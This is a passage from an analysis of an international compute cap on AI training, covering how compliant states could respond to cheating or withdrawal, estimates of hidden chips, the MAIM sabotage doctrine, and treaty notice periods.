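In Gan's game, a compliant state that detects a breakout can either restart or wait. Governments would have other options, including sanctions, sabotage and renegotiation. These differ in whether they shorten the time the compliant state is exposed, lengthen the time the rival needs to catch up, or only penalize the rival.

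**Restarting** ends the exposure, but it also brings back the race that the cap was meant to prevent. A rival will fear this response only if it believes the compliant state would rather race than wait. Under Gan's third proposition, a state prefers to race when the control it recovers by restarting, multiplied by its chance of surviving the race, exceeds the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to everything else it values. In the example, restarting recovers half of control, which is worth 2, and the chance of survival is 60%, so the expected gain is 1.2. Development costs 0.6 more than waiting, and racing adds 20 percentage points of risk to survival, which is worth 1, so the combined loss is 0.8. The threat is believable because the gain exceeds the loss.

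A compliant state's threat to race in response stops being believable if a race looks dangerous enough. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, a compliant state would prefer to wait once the chance of catastrophe in a race passed about 53%. Gan also runs the game with the much higher risks of the scenario the model is based on, where the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race from the first day and 2.3% after a full 36-month pause. At those risks, the leader would let the follower go ahead. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it.

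Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader would restart if it found cheating. By month 10.4 the response window is too short. At this level of danger, the threat to restart can sustain the agreement only between months 6.1 and 10.4, so the agreement depends on something else for the first six months.

When Gan assumes a lower, 28% chance that a race causes catastrophe, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less, so neither country will pay much for inspections. The agreement fails at month 0.1, or at month 5.3 if inspections cost half as much.

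Waiting gives the lowest payoff in Gan's main example, 0.6. A compliant state loses less by waiting if the pause has an end date and the state has kept its chips, as in the case where the leader waited 36 months and still finished first. A state might also wait because it doubts the evidence. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, but real governments would argue about ambiguous evidence while the rival kept training.

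**Sanctions** punish the cheater but may not slow it. Restricting chips is the response most likely to affect who leads, but its effect in Gan's model is modest. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens a 12-month catch-up to 13.3 months, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Those figures assume that the restriction applies from the start of the breakout, and it would add less time if detection took several months. The threat of sanctions might still help to deter cheating if the cheater depended on trade with the states making the threat.

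Renegotiation could produce a new agreement with tighter inspections, but talks use up warning time. If the follower's catch-up time is 8.61 months and detection takes six, the parties have about two and a half months to negotiate and, if the talks fail, to restart. A compliant state would have reason to insist that the rival stop cheating, and let inspectors confirm it, before talks began. Gan does not model renegotiation, but suggests that the prospect of repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because each side would have more future agreements to lose by cheating.

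Changing the terms before anyone cheats looks more promising. The parties could require faster detection in later years, schedule an earlier end to the pause, or commit to equal, verified safety research. In Gan's example, the safety research lowers the risk under compliance by about a third. This makes cooperation more valuable and keeps the agreement supportable until month 25.5, as long as verifying the research adds little to the cost of inspections.

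### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known doctrine of sabotage is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals threaten to disable the project. Its rivals would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say this standoff may soon exist between major powers and could be made stable, and they deny calling for attacks.

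Under a compute cap, sabotage would lengthen the cheater's catch-up time instead of shortening the compliant state's exposure. A state that thought a race too dangerous to join could still threaten sabotage, but its threat to restart would not be credible. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that frontier projects are vulnerable because their data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most developers is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also think wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations.

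#### Where to draw the line

Much of the criticism concerns the point at which a state should attack. Hendrycks gives the example of a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that developers approach full automation gradually, so a rival can never point to a single step as the equivalent of a missile launch. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a line drawn there would come very late, perhaps too late for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between automated research and superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them.

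A compute cap would remove part of this difficulty. MIRI recommends drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A FLOP limit and a requirement to declare large clusters would set lines of this kind.

The inspections that come with a cap treaty would also help with a circularity that MIRI identifies in the original doctrine: states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state that expelled the inspectors would bring the problem back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 analysis, makes stability depend on each side having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, and treats both as things governments can increase.

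#### Whether an attack would work

An attack might only delay the cheater, because a developer whose training run is corrupted can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI, and AI chips vary in design and are spread across different sites and operators. In the exercises MIRI describes, where players act as the American and Chinese governments, sabotage slowed both sides' projects but never halted them.

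Sabotage that only delays the cheater could be enough to preserve a lead, since a four-month setback would add four months to its catch-up time. But the attacker has to find the site first, so sabotage would be least useful against the small covert programmes that are hardest to detect.

A delay may be too mild to deter cheating, however. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is attacked, so it may as well try. Under Gan's payoffs, if sabotage restored the balance that would exist had everyone complied with the pause, and the cheater lost only its spending on development, a discovered cheater would get 1.9 instead of the 1.0 of a race. Inspectors would then need a 54% chance of timely detection to deter cheating, not 32%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer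 that the threat is useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival, because the rival must spend money protecting its projects, which reveals its intentions.

#### Whether anyone would carry it out

An attack on a data centre could start a war, and fear of that might deter the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also note that governments now see training AI models as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. A treaty would make strikes somewhat more acceptable, since a state that struck an undeclared cluster would at least be acting against a violation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to shift anyway once security officials understand the stakes.

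Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough probabilities on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered by an American superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements about a world without a cap, and a treaty could raise the figure by making violations clearer or lower it by giving states other ways to respond.

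Protecting AI projects from attack makes the problem harder, because under a compute cap the same measures could shelter both a compliant state's data centres and a cheater's forbidden training run. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* accordingly favours keeping AI projects vulnerable. Other researchers at RAND recommend the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

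## Discovered cheating

Cheating can leave compliant states with less warning than any other ending, because the forbidden work starts before they know about it. They get no notice period to offset the time they need to detect the cheating and restart their own work. If detection takes longer than the cheater needs to catch up, their warning time is zero.

After compliant states notice an anomaly, they still have to make an accusation, deal with the accused state's denials, work out who was responsible and decide what to do. The cheater can keep training during all of these steps.

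### From an anomaly to a decision

Chip smuggling offers the closest evidence on the early steps. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the officials who enforce the rules look for chips missing from their recorded locations, much as treaty inspectors would. Epoch AI describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of 50,000 chips does not show where they went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. Ten months later C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit trade, could say only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

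Turning suspicion into a formal accusation takes longer still. American prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent it on to China. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the front company long before the charges became public. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that servers worth $510 million, about a fifth of the total, reached China. For the rest, they rely partly on inference, because the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. A government accusing another of breaking a treaty would not need proof fit for a criminal court, but it would have to persuade its allies and its own legislature, probably without revealing how it knew.

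The accused state will then dispute the evidence. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could also block an inspection of itself. A dispute can last for years even when the accuser has no doubts, as happened under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. According to American officials, Russia was testing a forbidden missile by about 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013, accused it publicly in 2014 and gave notice of withdrawal in 2019. Russia denied throughout that the missile exceeded the range limit.

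Other governments may also not know who was responsible for a hidden cluster. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in China selling restricted chips online, so a government accused of cheating could plausibly answer that a private company had acted alone, and offer to shut it down. The government's failure to control the company might still break the treaty. But other governments would have less reason to resume training over one company's offence than over a national programme, and they would lose time finding out which it was.

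Delays that each look reasonable can together use up a whole lead. If the first anomaly appears four months after the forbidden work begins, and accusation, dispute and attribution take two months each, compliant states recognise the breach in month ten. If they then need two months to restart, the violator has had 12 months of forbidden work, exactly the catch-up time in Gan's main example. These durations are invented, and the real cases above took far longer.

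In 1961, the debate on arms control concentrated on whether inspectors could catch violations. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *After Detection—What?*, published that year in *Foreign Affairs*, that catching them was not enough. A government tempted to cheat also considers whether the other side's reaction will outweigh what it gains from the violation, and it may conclude that the reaction will be weak. So before signing, a government should know that it could both detect a violation and respond to it politically, legally and militarily.

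*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty as an example of discovered cheating. The other parties knew of the breaches but lacked the political will to enforce the terms, so Germany faced no consequences that might have stopped it. A compute cap would be even harder to enforce, because a compliant government would have to restart a race it feared, based on evidence its rival denied.

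The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how slow both detection and reaction can be. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1975, but it secretly kept expanding its programme. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. Britain and the United States learned how large the programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. They raised it privately with Soviet leaders in 1990, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. In those 17 years the United States neither left the convention nor resumed making biological weapons. Data centres are easier to find than laboratories, so cheating on a compute cap should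 be detected sooner, but that gives no reason to expect a faster reaction.

### How many chips a state could hide

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) gives some idea of how many chips can move without the authorities noticing. Epoch AI averaged two calculations. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents reported missing in indictments and by journalists, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000.

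Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its plausible range is 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote, and both ranges allow very different totals. An earlier estimate by a ChinaTalk analyst, 452,000, is reasonably close to Epoch AI's. But that estimate and the seller-based half of Epoch AI's both build on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so the earlier estimate isn't independent confirmation.

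Smuggled chips may be visible to the Chinese government, since selling them is legal inside China and sellers advertise. If China joined a cap in good faith, it could trace many of them. If it joined intending to cheat, it could hold back smuggled chips and others it had bought legally or made itself. The estimate therefore shows how poorly outsiders can count chips in China, but it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the size of a covert programme.

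The most detailed estimate of what a state could hide comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes "Plan A", an agreement that the group recommends but does not predict. Under Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments could trace the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the share of chips in large, declarable data centres at about 99%.

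According to the scenario's technical supplement, as a reader quotes it under *Additional Research for Plan A*, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million that the scenario assumes will exist worldwide by the start of 2029. The top of the range is close to the 1.5% of chips that Alexander says might never be traced.

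Plan A's figures look optimistic beside Epoch AI's. Smuggled chips alone, about 660,000 of them, made up about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A assumes would go untracked. Part of the difference is timing, since the same number of chips would be only 0.3% of a later stock of 200 million. But Epoch AI also estimates that smuggling tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 480,000 in 2025. To track 98.5% of compute, the two governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now, and start before either side had hidden much.

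### Would a covert programme succeed?

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert programme would succeed, which requires staying undetected and advancing fast enough to matter, at less than 10%. Alexander says a programme using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. He ranks the danger of a covert programme second, behind the deal falling apart.

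The estimate is a judgement about one favourable scenario, in which the American government makes only good decisions. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert programmes and that substantial uncertainty remains. One team member adds in the discussion that such programmes would be much more worrying if the deal began deep into an intelligence explosion, with AI systems rapidly improving their successors.

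The figure also depends on rules that a compute cap would not have. Under Plan A, both countries keep training stronger models, raising the permitted level together, and get most of their progress from more chips. Plan A restricts new algorithms because they, unlike chips, leak to covert programmes. A covert programme would therefore have to catch up with rivals who kept improving, using a small fraction of their chips. If a cap instead stopped compliant developers from advancing at all, the same programme would have a better chance of catching up.

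Better algorithms could undermine either plan. In the debate over the scenario, one critic argues that researchers who are free to publish will probably discover a learning method efficient enough to build dangerous AI on modest hardware. Another reader replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If the critic is right, a few thousand hidden chips could be enough to build dangerous AI, and counting the rest would give little protection.

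### Larger programmes are faster and easier to find

A state planning to cheat must choose how many chips to hide. More chips speed up its research but need more electricity, buildings and staff, all of which inspectors could find. At 700 watts per chip, 500,000 H100s draw 350 megawatts before cooling, and 20,000 draw 14 megawatts. Newer chips do the same work with less power, which makes cheating easier to hide.

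Rerunning Gan's constant-speed formula with fewer chips gives a rough estimate of how much slower a smaller programme would be. Gan does not calculate these cases. The follower again starts six months behind and, using its normal share of its country's chips, would need 12 months to catch a stopped leader. Under Gan's square-root rule, cutting its chips to a quarter halves the speed of its own research. The formula does not specify whether the follower would also learn more slowly from the leader's methods, so the table shows both possibilities. The chip counts assume a national stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, about what China had at the end of 2025.

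| Chips in the covert programme, compared with the normal effort | If the normal effort used the whole stock (H100-equivalents) | Catch-up time if copying is as fast as before (months) | Catch-up time if copying slows as much as its own research (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000,000 | 12 | 12 |
| A quarter | 500,000 | 16 | 24 |
| A tenth | 200,000 | 20 | 38 |
| A hundredth | 20,000 | 28 | 120 |

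The smallest programme takes either ten years or, more alarmingly, a little over two. The longer figure is near Alexander's estimate of more than a decade, though his estimate is for a different goal. The true figure is probably between the two, because a developer can read about a rival's method without many chips but usually needs chips to test it and train a model with it.

A slower programme also has to stay hidden for longer. If inspectors have the same chance of finding it every month, a 28-month programme must be 2.3 times harder to find than a 12-month one to be as likely to finish unnoticed, and a 120-month programme must be ten times harder. Using 20,000 chips instead of 2 million might well make a programme that much harder to detect through satellites and power records, but it would do less to prevent leaks by people. A small programme still needs skilled researchers, and each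 extra year gives them more opportunity to defect or talk.

If inspectors successfully track every new chip from the factory, a covert programme is weaker in one respect than the follower in Gan's model. The follower's stock of chips doubles every six months, which shrinks the response window. The covert programme has only the chips it hid at the start, and some of those will fail, so the window would stay open much longer.

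### The dispute over who would cheat

Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, argue that a treaty would bind only one side. They think China wants arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat. American courts enforce treaties, so American companies would more or less obey, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare the cheating they expect with that of Germany under Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They also say that China is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it gains from slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up.

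Supporters of Plan A accept much of the premise. Alexander says the two governments do not trust each other, so any deal must be "trustless", meaning that each side would gain from it even if the other tried as hard as it could to cheat. Each country's auditors would work in the other's data centres and chip factories, using monitoring technology that he thinks would take one or two years to get ready. China's intentions would then matter less than what it could do unobserved. Dodge and Hochberg's argument about intentions does not rebut this, although a state that meant to cheat could still obstruct the auditors.

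The article argues against verification itself. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and an inspector would see no change. The article says that chips' working hours, model weights, engineers and electricity cannot be subjected to inspections or ceilings. Most of this comes from a part that, according to the article, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 largely wrote. The objection is strong against a ban on particular uses of AI but weaker against a limit on training, since inspectors can count chips and measure a site's power use without knowing what a model is for. It is also hard to reconcile with the article's own proposal to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access. To enforce that, American officials must track many of the same chips from outside China, and the article says they do this badly now. A treaty would let at least some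 of them inspect from inside China.

The claim that American companies would obey is weaker. The largest smuggling case so far concerns employees of an American server maker. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services, and customers in China who kept using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI nominally banned the country. Only the smuggling case involves an alleged breach of export rules. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, those rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips in data centres abroad, and the ban on users in China was OpenAI's own policy. If prosecutors prove the smuggling charges, they will have shown that American law does not guarantee compliance. The cloud cases suggest that companies could comply with a treaty's terms and still help Chinese developers, unless those terms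 covered rented chips.

The American government could cheat as well. In the discussion of the scenario, one participant expects that the Chinese and American governments could each build covert programmes with more compute and knowledge than anyone else. If both also knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could use it in secret. The United States has more chips to divert and classified facilities to hide them in. Since it is also ahead, a secret American programme would extend its lead, while China would have no lead to fall back on.

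A secret programme would probably come to light sooner in the United States, which has a free press, listed companies and courts that hear whistleblowers, than in China. American inspectors would then take longer to detect a violation than Chinese inspectors, so a treaty with identical rules for both countries would leave the United States more exposed to undetected cheating. Negotiating better access for inspectors could narrow the difference but not remove it.

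A reader of the AI Futures Project's follow-up post on further research raises a different objection to the figure of less than 10%. China's real aim might be to slow America, in which case it would gain even if a covert programme failed. But China would get most of that benefit by complying. A covert programme would add a small chance of victory and a larger chance of being caught, which would end the slowdown. The objection is therefore a better argument for the United States refusing a cap than for expecting China to cheat.

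### What compliant states may lawfully do

Unless a treaty has its own rule on violations, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies. It covers a "material breach", meaning either an invalid repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A forbidden training run would almost certainly qualify, but a few undeclared chips might not, and the accused state would have a strong incentive to argue that they don't. China is a party to the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

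If only two states had signed the cap, a material breach by one would let the other suspend or terminate it. If many had signed, the other parties could do so if they all agreed. A single state may also suspend the treaty for itself if a breach by one party "radically changes" the position of every other. Lawyers' usual example is a disarmament treaty, and a compute cap would fit the description well. An American government could therefore free its developers from the cap without waiting for every other party to agree.

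The procedure is slow by the standards of AI development. Under Article 65, a state that invokes a breach must notify the other parties and normally give them at least three months to object, except in cases of "special urgency". If any of them objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. In Gan's main example, the response window two years into a pause is 5.74 months, so a three-month wait would take more than half of it. A compliant state would surely claim urgency, and the accused state would contest the claim. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own terms for a breach, so the drafters of a cap could avoid this delay by agreeing on a shorter period in advance.

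The law also applies only if a breach took place. A state that suspends the cap and resumes large training runs because of evidence that turns out to be wrong has itself broken the treaty, and a state that wanted to leave anyway could accuse another of cheating as a pretext. Suspension is safer than termination here, because the cap can come back into force if inspectors clear the accused.

Scher and colleagues' MIRI draft also includes a different kind of response, called "protective actions". If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, other parties may take necessary and proportionate steps to stop it, from cyber operations and chip seizures to military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, the parties must first try milder measures such as sanctions. They must also limit the harm to others, explain the action publicly where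 they can, and stop when the threat ends. The parties agree in advance not to treat a protective action that meets these conditions as an act of aggression.

These provisions are meant to settle Iklé's question in advance. A government deciding how to respond would already have a list of steps to which the other parties had consented. But the conditions leave room for argument about what counts as credible or proportionate, and a nuclear-armed state under attack might not feel bound by its earlier promise.

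Protective actions would also change who leads afterwards. Under Article 60, the compliant state frees its own developers to race, whereas under the MIRI draft it keeps them paused and tries to stop the cheater. If that works, the cap stays in place, the cheater loses hardware, and the other developers keep their positions, except for any advantage the cheater retains from what its researchers learned and still remember.

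### Which developers start ahead

If the cap collapses, which kind of developer leads depends largely on when the cheating was discovered. A small state-directed project that is discovered late may have the strongest model in the world, despite having far fewer chips than the large companies. If the project is discovered early, it has made little progress, and the large commercial laboratories in the compliant states can resume with most of their lead.

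Discovery also lets the cheater use more chips. Until then it can use only those it has hidden. Once compliant states accuse it, it has less reason to hide, and it can copy its new model and methods to the declared data centres where most of its chips are. The table shows this for a covert programme with a tenth of the rival's normal chip stock. It assumes that copying is as fast as before and that the rival can switch to its full stock immediately.

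| Months of secret work before discovery | Original gap still open | Months to catch up if it stays hidden | Months to catch up with the full stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41% | 13.6 | 7.2 |
| 12 | 14% | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 2% | 1.6 | 0.5 |

A compliant state that needs four months to restart would keep its lead if it found the programme after six months, but not after 12. If copying slowed with the size of the programme, half the gap would remain after a year and the state would have about eight months left. In both cases, an accusation shortens the remaining time, so a government has good reason to finish its plans for restarting before it accuses anyone. It might keep quiet for some weeks to do so, though inspectors and allies would be unhappy to learn of this afterwards.

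Moving declared chips to forbidden work would be hard to miss, and inspectors in those data centres could report it within days. This would settle most arguments about whether the state was cheating, so the compliant state would lose less time proving it. The outcome would then depend mainly on how quickly the compliant state's own developers could start.

If discovered cheating ended the cap, the developers best placed to lead would be those with many chips and a training run already planned. Plan A requires AI research to be public, so no commercial laboratory could build up an advantage in secret methods, and their order after a collapse would depend more on chips. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, objects that Plan A stockpiles "dry tinder", large amounts of compute kept away from research on stronger models. *Additional Research for Plan A* reports the worry that developers could quickly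 redirect this compute if the agreement broke down. The same would be true of any cap that allowed chip production to continue. If the cheating were discovered early, the developers with the most chips, most of which are now American companies, would gain most from the stockpile.

If the discovery came late, the cheating state would have to decide whether to leave the model with the covert project or give it to the country's commercial developers. Giving it to them would make far more chips available for it, but would also make the weights easier to steal. A large company in a compliant state, once free to train and with many times the covert project's hardware, might repeat the cheater's advance within months, unless the cheater had used its lead to stop the company.

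## Announced withdrawal

A state that openly leaves a compute cap tells the other parties in advance when it will be free to train larger models. They learn this before it has done anything forbidden, so there is no detection delay, and compliant states are exposed only if they need longer than the notice period to restart. If they need six months and get four, the leaver can train larger models for two months before they can. But the leaver chooses when to announce its withdrawal, and it may have spent years preparing lawfully.

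### How a withdrawal clause works

A withdrawal clause lets one state leave a treaty without breaking it. Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and require it to tell the other parties what those events are. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, points out that the departing state can generally judge for itself whether the events qualify, and that most treaties of all kinds don't require a reason.

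During the notice period, a withdrawing party has the same duties as everyone else, and it remains responsible afterwards for any breach it commits before leaving. Under a cap, it would have to keep its training runs below the limit and admit inspectors until the last day. The other parties could use those months to count its chips and estimate how fast it would advance after leaving.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention lets a party leave only if the negotiators meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The party must also give 12 months' notice. Humphrey Waldock, who proposed an early version of the rule, listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. A compute cap without a clause might therefore have no lawful exit unless every party agreed to one. Helfer cites a random sample of 142 agreements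 in which 60% had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. Governments sometimes ignore Article 56. The United States, for example, left a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect.

The notice periods in major treaties range from three months to two years.

| Treaty or proposal | Notice period | Further terms |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | One notice ends the treaty for every party |
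| Vienna Convention, Article 56 | 12 months | Only for treaties with no withdrawal clause |
| Outer Space Treaty | 12 months | |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Longer if the leaver is in an armed conflict |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | The leaver gives up or disables its AI chips |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 6 months | The leaver explains the extraordinary events |
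| START | 6 months | The same |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 3 months | The leaver also notifies the UN Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | The same |
| New START | 3 months | The leaver explains the extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |

In an appendix on comparable treaties, Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. The mistake does not affect Finke's recommendation, which is based on how fast developers can build data centres.

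Three months' notice is short for a treaty. Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) studied notice periods in 86 agreements, probably the ones with exit clauses in the sample of 142 that Helfer cites. Finke's four months would be at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements require more notice. Helfer gives 12 and six months as the most common periods. According to Huysmans and Crombez's *Exit Clauses* (2016), more than half of the agreements in a later sample by Koremenos departed from the 12-month default.

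Koremenos and Nau also found that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when there is an enforcement problem, meaning that a party gains by defecting while the others comply. A compute cap would have a severe enforcement problem, so if the pattern holds, its negotiators would choose a long notice period. The nuclear treaties in the table don't fit the pattern well, perhaps because governments wanted to be able to leave quickly when their survival was at stake. The finding doesn't show that long notice prevented anyone from leaving, because it only concerns what negotiators chose.

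Long notice periods may make states more willing to sign an agreement. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, used data on 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although such agreements were rare. They also remark that 24 months' notice is little more burdensome for a state than 12. In AI, the extra year would be a much greater burden, because developers can gain a great deal of capability in that time.

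### Preparing before the announcement

Under a cap on training, a state can still build data centres, connect them to the grid, train engineers, buy chips for serving customers and plan its first large training run in detail. The MIRI draft's controls on new chips would limit some of this, but most of the groundwork would still be legal.

A state can gain months on its rivals by starting construction before it announces its withdrawal. The fastest planned gigawatt site takes 12 months to build. A state that broke ground eight months before giving four months' notice could open the site on the day its withdrawal took effect. A rival that began building only at the announcement would finish eight months after the first site opened. Satellites would show the site going up, but the rival might not know its purpose, because a data centre meant for customers looks much the same as one meant for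 training.

A state with large data centres can expand training by reassigning chips that serve customers instead of building new facilities. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The same notice period would therefore protect American developers better than Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would more often have to build data centres before they could expand training.

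The Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961 shows how little warning an announcement can give. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing in late 1958 under an informal moratorium, with no inspections and no agreed notice period. At the end of August the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and on 1 September it exploded the first bomb of a long series. President John F. Kennedy later accused the Soviet government of preparing in secret while negotiations continued. The United States carried out an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet one but did not resume atmospheric testing until late April 1962, almost eight months after the announcement.

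### When the other parties become free

If a treaty has only two parties, one party's withdrawal ends it for both on the same day. If it has many, the others normally stay bound until they withdraw too, and a long notice period can then put them at a disadvantage.

Suppose the treaty requires 12 months' notice, and a compliant state takes two months to decide how to respond to another state's notice and four more to prepare. It is ready to train in month six, six months before the withdrawing state is free to leave. But if it gives its own notice only after deciding, in month two, it remains bound until month 14, two months after the withdrawing state. A longer notice period doesn't close this gap, because it delays both dates equally.

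The compliant state can avoid the problem by giving notice on the same day as the withdrawing state and deciding later whether to leave. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. Drafters could also add a clause that frees every party on the date the first one leaves, although one departure would then end the whole cap.

States that can revoke their notice may also be tempted to bluff. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to press for changes and later rejoined both. A state could announce its exit from a compute cap to extract a higher limit, and each time its rivals would have to pay for preparations or gamble that it was bluffing. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993 and suspended it just before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it could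 withdraw almost at once because the earlier notice had nearly run out. A cap could prevent such a quick exit by requiring any state that revokes its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

### Four months or twelve

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because of a threat from outside the treaty. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, while some states with much weaker AI industries do not. One of these states then acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty limit, which puts it roughly level with the leading signatories, and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so four months' notice would free the signatories from the cap in time to stay ahead.

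On this reasoning, four months is the longest notice the signatories can safely accept, because they stay under the cap while the outsider builds. Even four months could be too long. If the signatories noticed the construction after one month and took two to decide, they would be free of the cap in month seven, three months after a site built at record speed could open. If the outsider needed 12 months to build a gigawatt site, the signatories would be free five months before it opened. Finke adds that construction may get faster, and that the problem might shrink if governments could monitor chips worldwide.

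The signatories could also end the treaty or waive its notice period at any time if they all agreed, and an outsider close to overtaking them would give them a shared reason to do so. The four-month limit would matter mainly if one signatory objected, perhaps because it was friendly with the outsider. Finke includes a withdrawal clause largely because of outsiders, and would not recommend one if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

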